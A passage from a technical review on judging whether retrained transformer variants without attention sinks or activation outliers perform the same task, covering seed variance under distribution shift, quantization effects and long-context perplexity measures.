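D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to pretraining by pretraining a larger BERT from five seeds and fine-tuning each result 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI again stayed within about one point, while scores on most diagnostic sets varied much more. A network's rank on MNLI barely predicted its rank on HANS (correlation 0.07). Networks from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so the pretraining seed mattered even after fine-tuning.

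They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from different seeds. The last column below is calculated from the standard deviations, assuming a normal distribution.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | 95% of same-recipe pairs differ by less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.11 points | 0.3 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
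| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The spread in scores between runs is about 20 times as large on pixelated images as on standard ones. On ObjectNet, accuracy is low but the runs still have similar scores. A hard test therefore does not necessarily have a large spread, and researchers have to measure the spread for each test.

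### Effective robustness

More accurate networks usually also do better under a shift, so a raw out-of-distribution score partly reflects general accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) separates the two by fitting a trend β to ordinary networks. The trend predicts accuracy under the shift from in-distribution accuracy, and the effective robustness of a network f is whatever the trend does not predict:

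ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), the trend is a straight line after a logit transformation, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

Suppose w = 1 and b = −1. A baseline with 80 per cent in-distribution accuracy should then score 59.5 per cent under the shift, and a variant with 82 per cent should score 62.6 per cent. If the baseline scores 59.5 per cent and the variant scores 61.0 per cent, the variant is 1.5 points better under the shift, but its effective robustness is −1.6 points. The 2020 paper calls the raw gain relative robustness and argues that a useful intervention should improve both.

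If the baseline and the variant have the same in-distribution accuracy, β is the same for both and cancels out. The difference in effective robustness then equals the difference in accuracy under the shift, so a retraining experiment that matches in-distribution accuracy well needs no fitted trend. When the match is imperfect, the loss-to-loss curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues could serve as β for language models.

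### Language models from different seeds

The largest recent experiment on pretraining seeds used very small models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 six-layer transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements contained no coordinates, so the models had to infer the map from them. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while each test example combined cities from both groups.

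Accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, although the final pretraining losses lay within a 5 per cent band. That band (about 0.1 nats for a loss of 2) is wide by the standards of the outlier studies, but the variation persisted when Yang and Park controlled for loss more tightly. Only 15 of the 278 runs reached 30 per cent accuracy, and 2 of those were among the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss.

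Yang and Park traced the differences to the models' internal maps of the cities. Training two unlucky models to imitate a lucky model's internal vectors raised their accuracy to 27 and 28 per cent, while training them to imitate its predictions left it at about 7 per cent. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, pretraining loss could hardly have revealed this difference in internal vectors. A similar transfer of internal vectors worked in language models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but the sevenfold spread comes only from the artificial task.

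Some abilities are nearly all or nothing. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that performance can split into two groups across seeds on tasks including multiple-choice questions and grammatical generalization. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links such jumps in performance to when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs. Most methods for removing sinks change the attention mechanism, so they could plausibly change how often runs learn those patterns, even if the average loss stays the same.

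The random seed usually matters less on ordinary tests, as van der Wal and colleagues showed with their runs. But in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models trained from different seeds agree less on rare words than on frequent ones, which is a reason to expect more disagreement on specialized text.

### Different optimizers and architectures

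In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-sized models with each optimizer and tested them on web text with artificial typos. Over three seeds, average perplexity was 37.89 with Muon and 39.70 with Adam, a difference of 0.047 nats. The standard deviations were 0.16 and 0.23, so seed noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

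Ruan and colleagues gave both optimizers, Muon and Adam, the same training budget but did not stop them at the same loss. Muon often predicts clean text better too, so only the part of its advantage on noisy text that exceeds what its clean-text advantage would predict could count as effective robustness. For a simplified one-layer classifier, however, the paper proves that Muon reaches any given loss with a larger average margin than Adam. The margin is the gap between the score of the correct answer and the highest wrong score, so when it is larger, changing the answer takes more noise.

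The ranking of the two optimizers may depend on how long training lasts. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that Muon always reached the lower pretraining loss, but that with enough pretraining text, AdamW's models learned new tasks with less forgetting. On one set of mathematics questions, the reversal came at 320 tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters and at 10 for models with 600 million. Li and colleagues explain this by robustness to changes in a model's outputs, which they measure as

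(score of the correct token − average score of the wrong tokens) / standard deviation of the wrong scores

Models trained with Muon had the larger ratio after short training, but those trained with AdamW did after long training. This is a different kind of robustness from tolerance of typos, but the reversal shows that comparing models only after short training could suggest the wrong direction for an effect.

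*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) offers more direct evidence that in-distribution loss does not determine behaviour on other text. It describes a path through weight space from a solution found by AdamW to one found by Muon. Along the path, loss on the training distribution stayed close to a weighted average of the losses at the two ends, while loss on other text fell below that average.

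Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared a Llama and a Mamba network with equal loss on FineWeb-Edu and found that their losses differed by 0.05 on average across five corpora. This suggests that architecture may affect robustness, but distinguishing such an effect from chance would require several seeds of each network.

### Judging a variant against the baseline's spread

If two runs of the baseline recipe can easily differ by 6 points on pixelated images, then a variant that scores 6 points below its baseline has not been shown to be less robust. Seed noise affects ordinary measures too, but under a shift it can be so large that the usual handful of runs is too few to be useful. Two runs of each recipe would be enough to establish a match to within 1 point with a 90 per cent interval on standard images, but pixelated images would require more than 30 of each, even if the two averages were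 identical and the variant's runs varied no more than the baseline's.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) measures the effect of training a model briefly on an artificial language before ordinary pretraining. Across three seeds, this raised the average score on standard tests by 1.7 to 1.9 points, while the baseline varied by only 0.5. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. There, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points and the baseline varied by 1.6, so an experiment with a single seed could have shown either harm or benefit.

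For all-or-nothing abilities, the share of runs that succeed is a better measure than the average score, but comparing shares takes many runs. If eight of ten baseline runs and five of ten variant runs solve a task, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.35, so even twenty training runs would not show whether the underlying success rates differ.

Averaging over many kinds of corruption reduces the variation between seeds. For a smaller image classifier, Ruan and colleagues report standard deviations between seeds of 0.09 to 0.22 points on an average of 15 corruptions at five strengths. This average can show that a variant is about as robust overall, but it can hide a serious weakness to one corruption. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models from the same recipe differ in which adversarial prompts succeed against them, so an average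 over attacks can also hide specific weaknesses.

Part of any measured spread between models comes from the particular test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that the error rates of 1,000 fine-tuned copies of BERT had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on a paraphrase test, but estimates that it would be 0.21 with unlimited questions. The larger figure is the right one for judging a difference measured on that test, but it would exaggerate how much the models really differ. D'Amour and colleagues checked for this and found more variation than randomly scattered errors would produce on ObjectNet (p = 0.002), but not on the standard images (p = 0.203).

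### Whether the criterion should include robustness

The argument for leaving robustness out is that training never selected for it, so robustness cannot explain why a structure arose. Underspecification strengthens this argument, because if two baseline runs reach the same loss and only one is robust, reaching that loss does not require robustness.

D'Amour and colleagues apply this reasoning to stereotypes. They fine-tuned 100 BERT models to judge how similar two sentences are, and measured how closely each model's associations between gender and profession followed American employment figures. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and had little to do with accuracy, so they conclude that accurate prediction does not require strong gendered associations. Their runs differed only in random seed, but researchers draw the same inference about sinks from retraining experiments.

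However, people act on claims that a structure is dispensable. An engineer who removes sinks from a model will expose that model to users who make typos and attackers who look for weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues recommend explicit tests for every required behaviour that held-out accuracy does not guarantee. These tests are still needed when robustness varies between seeds, because a change of training recipe can make robust runs rarer without affecting the loss.

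Training on web text does reward some robustness, because web pages contain typos, dialects and odd formatting, and a model that handles them predicts those pages better. Even in the BERT experiments, where the training sentences were cleaner, accuracy on misspelled input had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with ordinary accuracy. But the objective measures only total loss, so a variant that handles typos worse and something else better can score the same. A weakness on typos would therefore still not show that the objective required the missing structure.

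The two sides are mostly arguing about different claims, each based on a different reading of "task". Robustness belongs in the criterion only when the claim is that engineers can safely leave out a structure. Anyone making that claim has to specify which shifts it covers, since nobody can test them all. The baseline's spread determines how small a difference an experiment can detect, but it should not set the tolerance by itself. When baseline runs score anywhere from 0 to 66 per cent, both the baseline and a variant that scores within that range can be unfit for use.

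### Robustness in studies of sinks and outliers

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports empirical and theoretical connections between massive activations and region migration, a change in how a network divides its input space. Earlier work associates region migration with adversarial robustness. The paper also cites a 2024 study that linked large activations to robustness under natural shifts of ImageNet. If these links are causal and extend to language models, removing massive activations could make a model easier to attack without changing its loss.

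For sinks, one report hints at the opposite. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, credits a method called GasEraser with better robustness to adversarial inputs. The method moves attention from misleading text to the relevant parts of an image. The benefit may come from where the attention goes, in which case a model that merely lacks sinks would not share it.

Sun and colleagues already measured perplexity under a mild shift, from one web corpus to another, so their gated models are good candidates for harder tests. Text with artificial typos would be a simple test to run first. In Ruan and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation between seeds on such text was about 0.005 nats. If larger models vary no more than that, three runs of each recipe could establish a match to within about 0.01 nats.

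## Behaviour after quantization

Companies often run language models at lower precision than they were trained at, which saves memory and speeds up the arithmetic. Post-training quantization does this by rounding a trained network's weights, and sometimes its activations, from 16 bits to 8 or 4. The network isn't trained any further, so it can't adapt to the rounding errors. The main practical reason to retrain a network to remove outliers is that they make these errors much larger. Researchers therefore expect quantized performance to change when they remove the outliers, which makes it an awkward measure of whether the retrained network performs the same task.

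### Scale, round, multiply, rescale

Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplying activations by weights and adding up the products. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) uses the following simple n-bit scheme, with n = 4.

1. *Scale.* Divide the largest absolute value in a vector by the largest available integer, which is 127 for 8 bits and 7 for 4 bits. The result is the step, s = max|x| / (2^(n−1) − 1).
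2. *Round.* Divide every value by the step and round to the nearest integer.
3. *Multiply.* Do the same for the weights, with a step of their own, then multiply the integers and add up the products.
4. *Rescale.* Multiply the sum by both steps to return to the original units.

The activations 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and 60, with weights 0.6, −0.4, 0.5 and 0, have an exact weighted sum of 0.82. The 60 contributes nothing because its weight is 0.

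| Activations | Bits | Step | After rounding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the 60 | 8 | 0.47 | 0.47, −0.47, 0.94, 60 | 0.95 |
| Without the 60 | 8 | 0.006 | 0.498, −0.302, 0.800 | 0.82 |
| With the 60 | 4 | 8.6 | 0, 0, 0, 60 | 0 |
| Without the 60 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.46, −0.34, 0.80 | 0.83 |

At 8 bits, the outlier makes the quantization step 75 times coarser and the result 15 per cent too high. At 4 bits, it causes the other three values to round to zero.

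An outlier coarsens the rounding only of values that share its quantization step. A massive activation in a single token therefore affects every token if the whole layer shares one step, but only that token's vector if each token has its own. A residual sink is large for nearly every token, so it coarsens the rounding of nearly every token even when each has its own step. *QUIK* (2023) describes channels up to 100 times larger than the rest, and keeps them at higher precision while rounding the others to 4 bits.

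Another remedy is to rotate the vectors before rounding. If R is a rotation matrix, then

xW = (xR)(RᵀW)

so the product stays the same when the rotation is applied to the activations and undone in the weights. A Hadamard rotation spreads each channel evenly over all the others. An outlier of size m among d channels then adds only m/√d to each, so a value of 60 among 4,096 channels adds about 0.94. *QuaRot* (2024) builds such rotations into a trained network without changing its output, and reports that the 4-bit version keeps 99 per cent of the original accuracy on standard tests. *OffQ* (2026) is less optimistic and calls 4-bit quantization unreliable even with the best rotation methods.

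Rotation shows that two networks can give the same output for every input but respond differently to the same rounding. Before rounding, they would match on pretraining loss, on every benchmark and under every distribution shift. Quantized performance therefore depends on both the function a network computes and how the network represents it.

### Equal scores before rounding, unequal scores after

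Qiu and colleagues compared three mixture-of-experts models with 24.6 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. All three had gated attention, so most of the remaining outliers were residual sinks. One added PreAffine, the learned factor for each channel before normalization, and another added GatedNorm, the gate after normalization. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks. BF16 is the usual 16-bit format, and the 4-bit versions round both weights and activations.

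| Model | BF16 | 4 bits | Change | 4 bits with SmoothQuant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.71 | 50.89 | −1.82 | 51.23 | −1.48 |
| PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | −3.15 | 50.23 | −2.76 |
| GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | −1.36 | 53.56 | −1.23 |

SmoothQuant shrinks the activation channels that are hard to round and enlarges the matching weights to compensate. In their text, Qiu and colleagues quote the drops measured with SmoothQuant.

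In BF16, PreAffine is 0.28 points ahead of the baseline, which most researchers would accept as a match. At 4 bits, it is 1.05 points behind. Quantization lowers its score more than the baseline's on ten of the eleven benchmarks, so a single benchmark does not explain the reversal. The largest drops are on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, where PreAffine loses 8.9 points, the baseline 7.4 and GatedNorm 2.9. But there is only one trained model of each kind, and a second pair of PreAffine and baseline models might quantize differently.

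PreAffine was no easier to quantize than the baseline, even though it cut the largest activation in the residual stream from 1,960 to 988. Qiu and colleagues explain that PreAffine only relocates the outliers, by inflating a few channels just before normalization, whereas GatedNorm removes the need for them. GatedNorm's gates also tend to multiply larger values by smaller factors, which smooths the vectors that the next layer rounds.

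The explanation for GatedNorm is more convincing than the one for PreAffine. In both the baseline and PreAffine, a small weight after normalization shrinks the outlier channel before the next matrix multiplication, so it is not obvious why inflating that channel earlier should increase the rounding error. Qiu and colleagues don't measure where in the network the extra error arises.

### Training networks that survive rounding

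Researchers looking for networks that are easy to quantize have run several retraining experiments. In an early one, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) changed both the architecture and the optimizer (*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*).

The Outlier Protected block has no ordinary normalization layers. To keep training stable, the design scales down each block's contribution to the residual stream and normalizes the queries and keys inside attention. At 1.2 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 13.9, the same as the standard design. This result is relevant to the dispute over DynamicTanh because a network can evidently predict equally well without its main normalization layers. However, those changes compensate for the missing layers, and the run used only about 4 billion tokens.

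The other change is in how the optimizer sets step sizes. Adam and AdamW give every weight its own step size, which makes them diagonal preconditioners. This treats individual channels as special and can make a few of them more likely to grow. A non-diagonal preconditioner such as SOAP first rotates the weights into coordinates derived from the gradients, applies the AdamW rule there, and then rotates back.

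He and colleagues trained models with 125 million parameters on about 12 billion tokens and rounded weights and activations to 8 bits. These runs share the same peak learning rate and use no dropout:

| Architecture | Optimizer | Perplexity at full precision | Perplexity at 8 bits | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 15.40 | 59.0 | 1.34 |
| Standard | SOAP | 14.80 | 16.43 | 0.10 |
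| Gated attention | AdamW | 14.99 | 17.04 | 0.13 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 14.65 | 15.64 | 0.07 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 14.96 | 15.60 | 0.04 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 14.71 | 14.87 | 0.01 |

The three SOAP models are within 0.010 nats of each other at full precision but up to 0.100 nats apart at 8 bits. Results after rounding can also vary widely with the text sample used to set the rounding range. With the default settings, the standard AdamW model averaged a perplexity of 63.4 at 8 bits, with a standard deviation of 50.1 over three random samples. He and colleagues also trained larger models, of up to 7 billion parameters, but report only loss and outliers for them, so their quantization results cover only the smallest size.

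*Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with penalties and limits on its activations, and its 4-bit version was competitive with an ordinary 16-bit baseline.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined three changes. They replaced Adam with Muon for most weights, gave each normalization layer a single learned scale instead of one per channel, and added a learned matrix next to the embeddings to spread out any outliers that formed there. These are average scores on ten benchmarks for models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens:

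| Weights | Activations | Adam | Outlier-Safe Pre-Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16 bits | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| 4 bits | 8 bits | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| 4 bits | 4 bits | 26.8 | 37.5 |
| 4 bits, with a Hadamard rotation | 4 bits | 26.9 | 38.9 |

The models are nearly equal at 16 bits and still close with 8-bit activations, but they differ by more than 10 points with 4-bit activations. The Adam model's perplexity rose from 11.4 to about 80,000, so it could no longer predict text. After training on a trillion tokens, the outlier-safe model averaged 35.7 at 4 bits, compared with 26.5 for an Adam-trained model.

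Attention sinks remained in the outlier-safe models. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that massive activations can disappear while sinks stay, and it suggests that sinks alone need not make a model hard to quantize. The experiment gives less evidence about which change helped. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that Muon's effect still has to be separated from that of the changes to the architecture, and Park and colleagues themselves found that replacing Adam with Muon was not enough to remove the outliers.

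A simpler approach adds a penalty to the training objective. Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, add 0.01 times the average of

(|a| / 3)⁴

over all the activations a at the outputs of the blocks. An activation of 3 contributes 1 to this average before division, and one of 30 contributes 10,000, so the penalty mostly affects extreme values. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, it cut the largest activation seen during training from 823 to 17. Perplexity in BF16 improved from 20.04 to 18.68.

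Here the outliers were removed and nothing replaced them, so the result counts against the view that a network needs outliers or a substitute for them. But the improvement of 0.070 nats is larger than what Sun and colleagues gained by doubling their training text, which suggests that the baseline was easy to beat.

### When outliers don't predict the damage

Vlassis and colleagues tested whether measuring outliers shows which of two equally good networks is easier to quantize, as it would if outliers were the whole explanation. They trained models with up to six optimizers, stopped them at the same validation loss (2.57 nats at 1.5 billion parameters), and then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits. The last column below comes from separate models whose training already included 4-bit rounding.

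| Optimizer | Accuracy after rounding | Loss after rounding (nats) | Accuracy when trained with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 62.51% | 3.77 | 66.82% |
| Muon | 47.75% | 9.73 | 67.08% |
| Shampoo | 63.88% | 3.64 | 67.34% |

Vlassis and colleagues measured outliers by the ratio of the largest activation to the median. Muon's models had the lowest ratio and Shampoo's the highest, so the ratio would have predicted the opposite ranking of the one observed. Across optimizers, the ratio had almost no correlation with accuracy after rounding.

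They explain this by following the error through the network. Let h be the activations after a given module (a small unit such as a single layer) and h′ the same activations in the rounded network. The relative squared error splits exactly into three parts:

‖h′ − h‖² / ‖h‖² = A + B + C

A is the error carried over from earlier modules, B is the error added by the module's own rounding, and C is their interaction. Outliers mainly affect B, but in nearly every case A was much larger. The gain, which is the factor by which a module multiplies the error it receives, therefore matters most. For example, a gain of 1.05 over 100 modules would multiply an early error by about 130, while a gain of 1.02 would multiply it by about 7. The models trained with Muon had the highest gain in their linear layers.

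This doesn't contradict the finding that extreme outliers ruin a network, because the arithmetic of the step still holds within a single vector. But removing outliers doesn't guarantee that a network will be easy to quantize, and a variant can quantize badly for reasons unrelated to the missing structure. The ranking of optimizers also depended on model size. SOAP's 4-bit model was slightly more accurate than AdamW's at 125 million parameters (46.4 against 45.2 per cent), but far less accurate at 760 million (46.2 against 59.2). The good results that He and colleagues got with SOAP come from models at the small end of this range.

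The learning rate also affects how much a network loses when it is quantized. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) rounded checkpoints from six open training projects to 3 and 4 bits. In SmolLM3, the error from rounding stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens, then rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model, lowering the learning rate at different points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The error after the rate fell was about the same each time, so the amount of text was not the main cause. At similar validation loss, models trained with a higher peak learning rate lost less from rounding. Stronger weight decay had a similar but smaller effect, in line with earlier work by Ahmadian and colleagues.

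The likely reason is curvature, which may also explain why some models are hard to fine-tune. Rounding to a step s gives each weight an error with a variance of about s²/12. If these errors are independent and the network is at a minimum of its loss, the expected increase in loss is roughly

(s² / 24) · Tr(H)

where Tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian, the same measure of flatness that Liu and colleagues used. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the trace stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when it fell, as the rounding error did. Going from 4 bits to 3 makes the step 7/3 times as large and so multiplies the expected increase by about 5.4. Practical methods choose the rounding more cleverly than this, so the formula is only a guide.

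Both He and colleagues and Vlassis and colleagues found that higher learning rates produce larger outliers, which should make quantization worse. This is compatible with Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' results because their main method, GPTQ, rounds only the weights, where activation outliers matter much less. Both effects complicate retraining experiments. For example, Qiu and colleagues' plain DynamicTanh model had a much lower learning rate than its baseline, so the learning rate alone could explain a difference between the two after rounding.

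### The circularity problem

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether predicting text requires massive activations, and requires a variant to match the baseline on several measures, including the loss from rounding. The standard AdamW model in He et al. loses 1.34 nats when rounded to 8 bits. A variant without outliers might lose only 0.04 nats, and so would fail to match. To pass, a variant would have to be just as fragile, and if outliers cause the fragility, it would need outliers. The researcher would conclude that the task requires outliers, but only because the definition of the task included one of their effects.

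A one-sided test, which only requires the variant to be no worse than the baseline after rounding, removes this absurdity but is a poor substitute for a test at full precision. A variant with a perplexity of 20 both before and after rounding would easily beat the standard model's 59.0 at 8 bits, even though it predicts text 0.26 nats worse at full precision. Rounding damages the baseline so badly that almost any network robust to rounding would pass.

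Quantized performance is better reported as an effect of removing the structure than included in the match criterion. The effect is the variant's change in score from rounding minus the baseline's change. This is −3.15 − (−1.82) = −1.33 points for PreAffine and +0.46 points for GatedNorm. GatedNorm leads the baseline by 2.54 points at 4 bits, but most of that lead, 2.08 points, existed before rounding.

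Judging a variant by its behaviour after quantization is circular only to the extent that the structure causes that behaviour. If a variant quantizes badly because its layers amplify errors, as Muon's did, counting the bad result against it would not be circular. The result would still be irrelevant to whether training selected for the structure, because ordinary 16-bit training never measures the loss of a 4-bit copy.

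Quantization-aware training rounds weights and activations during every forward pass, so its objective is the loss of the rounded network. When a network is trained this way, the criterion for performing the same task should include quantized performance, even for a claim about what training selected for. With Muon, accuracy was 67.08 per cent under quantization-aware training and 47.75 per cent when rounding came afterwards. This suggests that training can find solutions that tolerate rounding when the objective favours them. The comparison is not exact, because the quantization-aware method also rotates the vectors and clips extreme values.

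The common 8-bit floating-point format can't represent values above 448. When Liang and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model in this format, the baseline collapsed to a perplexity of 169.81, but the same model reached 19.26 with a penalty on large activations. In this setting, the large activations that ordinary training produces hinder the model's performance on the task.

### Claims about models served at low precision

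The criterion should also include quantized performance when the claim is that engineers can remove a structure from a model they will run at 4 bits. The test should then use the score after rounding, not how far rounding lowered it, because users only run the rounded model. GatedNorm scores 53.43 at 4 bits, which is higher than the baseline's 52.71 in BF16. PreAffine, which passes at full precision, would fail at 4 bits under a tolerance of 1 point. *Survey of Optimizers* concludes that a model with a slightly worse loss in BF16 may be the better choice if it is much easier to quantize.

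A claim about whether a retrained network still performs the same task after quantization is incomplete without the number format. Qiu and colleagues found only minor changes at 8 bits, so a result for their variants at 4 bits is weak evidence about 8-bit use. Behaviour also depends on which values are rounded, how many of them share a step size, and which quantization method the engineer uses.

The outlier-free variant should be compared with a fully rotated baseline, because an engineer who can rotate a standard model after training may not need to retrain it without outliers. Park and colleagues' Adam model hardly improved with a Hadamard rotation, but they applied the rotation only to the feed-forward blocks. *QuaRot* rotates the inputs throughout the network and reports far smaller losses on other models.

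## Use of long contexts

Conversations, reports and program code can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and a model may need a fact from the beginning to continue the text at the end. Researchers studying attention sinks have a particular reason to test this, because later tokens keep attending to a sink however long the text becomes, and removing it could change how a network handles distance. Such a change would barely affect pretraining loss. In a 2025 comparison of models with and without sinks, a large difference appeared only after the researchers extended both models' context windows (the longest input a model can take).

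### Most tokens need only nearby text

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much preceding text a model needs to predict a token. Using passages from government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, they gave each of three open models more and more of the text before a chosen token until the model predicted it correctly and with some confidence. In passages of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75 to 80 per cent of cases.

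This covers only tokens that the models could predict correctly from the full text. The test is also lenient, since a longer context may still raise the probability of a token that was already the most likely one. When Vakilian and colleagues instead required the whole next-token distribution to stay close to the one from the full text, the models needed more of the text.

Few tokens depend strongly on distant text. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) evaluated models on long government reports, where only 1.42 per cent of the tokens did. Suppose that a variant's loss is 1 nat higher than the baseline's on each of those tokens and the same on the rest. A 1-nat increase means that the variant gives the right token 37 per cent of the probability that the baseline gives it. The variant's average loss would still be only 0.014 nats higher,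 and two runs of the same recipe in the mixture-of-experts routing study differed by almost as much.

A model can even have low perplexity on long text that it cannot use. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA2, with a 4,096-token window, had perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer contexts.

The test text is also a problem, because Sun and colleagues computed their perplexities on C4, which contains many short documents. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses C4 specifically to measure short-context prediction for this reason. That Sun and colleagues' variants match the baseline's perplexity on C4 is therefore weak evidence that they use distant text equally well.

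Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, give the averaging problem a mathematical form. Their task is to copy a string of bits. Suppose that a transformer correctly copies every beginning of some infinite string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for any small ε and every sufficiently large length, there is another string that the transformer copies wrongly, although its average loss on that string is below

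−ln(1 − γ) + ε

The proof relies on a continuity property of transformers with common position encodings, which is that two long strings that differ in very few places produce almost the same output. In the experiments, one string was all 0s and the other was all 0s except for a final 1. If a model gives that 1 a probability of 0.001, its loss on that bit is 6.9 nats, but this adds only 0.0007 nats to the average loss over 10,000 bits.

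### Perplexity on the tokens that need distant text

An obvious remedy is to average over only the tokens that matter. Fang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, proposed a measure called LongPPL that does this. A reference model predicts each token twice, once from the full preceding text and once from a short stretch just before the token. Let ℓ_full(t) and ℓ_near(t) be its losses on token t. The selected tokens are

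K = { t : ℓ_near(t) − ℓ_full(t) > 2 and ℓ_full(t) < 2 }

The first condition means that distant text makes the token more than 7.4 times as probable. The second excludes tokens that stay hard to predict, by requiring a probability above 13.5 per cent with the full text. LongPPL is the evaluated model's perplexity on the selected tokens alone:

LongPPL(M) = exp( Σ ℓ_M(t) / |K| ), summed over all t in K

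where ℓ_M(t) is the loss of model M with the full text.

Across nine models, Fang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between LongPPL and scores on LongBench, a set of tasks on long documents. For ordinary perplexity, the correlation was −0.18. Nine models is a small sample, and the 95 per cent intervals run from about −0.99 to −0.82 for LongPPL and from −0.75 to +0.55 for ordinary perplexity, but LongPPL is clearly the better guide. As with pretraining loss, though, the correlation may not hold for a variant without sinks.

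Qiao and colleagues add a useful control, ShortPPL, which averages over tokens that the reference model predicts *worse* when it has the distant text. If a variant matches its baseline on ShortPPL but not on LongPPL, it probably has a specific problem using distant text, whereas a variant that falls behind on both may just be a weaker model.

LongPPL is noisier than ordinary loss because it uses so few tokens. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), a sample of 50 documents of up to 32,768 tokens yielded 3,920 selected tokens. If single-token losses were independent with a standard deviation of 2 nats, their average would have a standard error of 0.03 nats, several times the gaps that divide the studies of outliers. Comparing two models on the same tokens would reduce this noise. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* skips documents with fewer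 than 10 selected tokens because their estimates are sometimes extremely large.

The reference model also limits what LongPPL can detect. If a sink-free variant could use distant text in ways that the reference model can't, LongPPL would not select the tokens it predicted that way.

Veličković and colleagues accept that LongPPL would reduce the averaging problem but argue that perplexity has a further fault, which is how it treats confidence. On a two-way choice, a model that is right with frequency a and always gives its answer a probability of 1 − γ has an average loss of

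−a · ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) · ln γ

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time with 80 per cent confidence has a loss of 0.50 nats, while one that is right 85 per cent of the time with 99 per cent confidence has a higher loss, 0.70 nats, although it answers more questions correctly. LongPPL can likewise give the more accurate model a worse score, so researchers also need tests that score answers as right or wrong.

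LongPPL also cannot replace ordinary perplexity on short inputs. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared reasoning strategies on short problems and found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

### Stretching the context window

RULER is a benchmark of artificial tasks, such as retrieving facts hidden in filler text or finding the most frequent words. Researchers can make its inputs as long as they like, so *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses it for controlled tests of length.

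How a model copes with unfamiliar lengths depends partly on its position encoding. Many current models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which splits each query and key vector into pairs of channels and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. In a head with d channels, the angle of pair i at position m is

m · b^(−2i/d) radians, for i from 0 to d/2 − 1

where b is a constant called the base. Attention scores then depend on the distance between two tokens, because only the difference between their angles matters. With 128 channels and a base of 10,000, the slowest pair needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn, so a training sequence of 4,096 tokens covers only 27 degrees of it. Longer texts produce angles that the network never met in training. Raising the base to 1 million slows the rotation, and the slowest pair then needs about 5 million tokens.

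YaRN extends the context window of a model already trained with RoPE. It slows the rotation of the slower pairs of dimensions, leaves the fastest pairs unchanged, and adjusts the scale of the attention scores. Researchers can apply it without further training.

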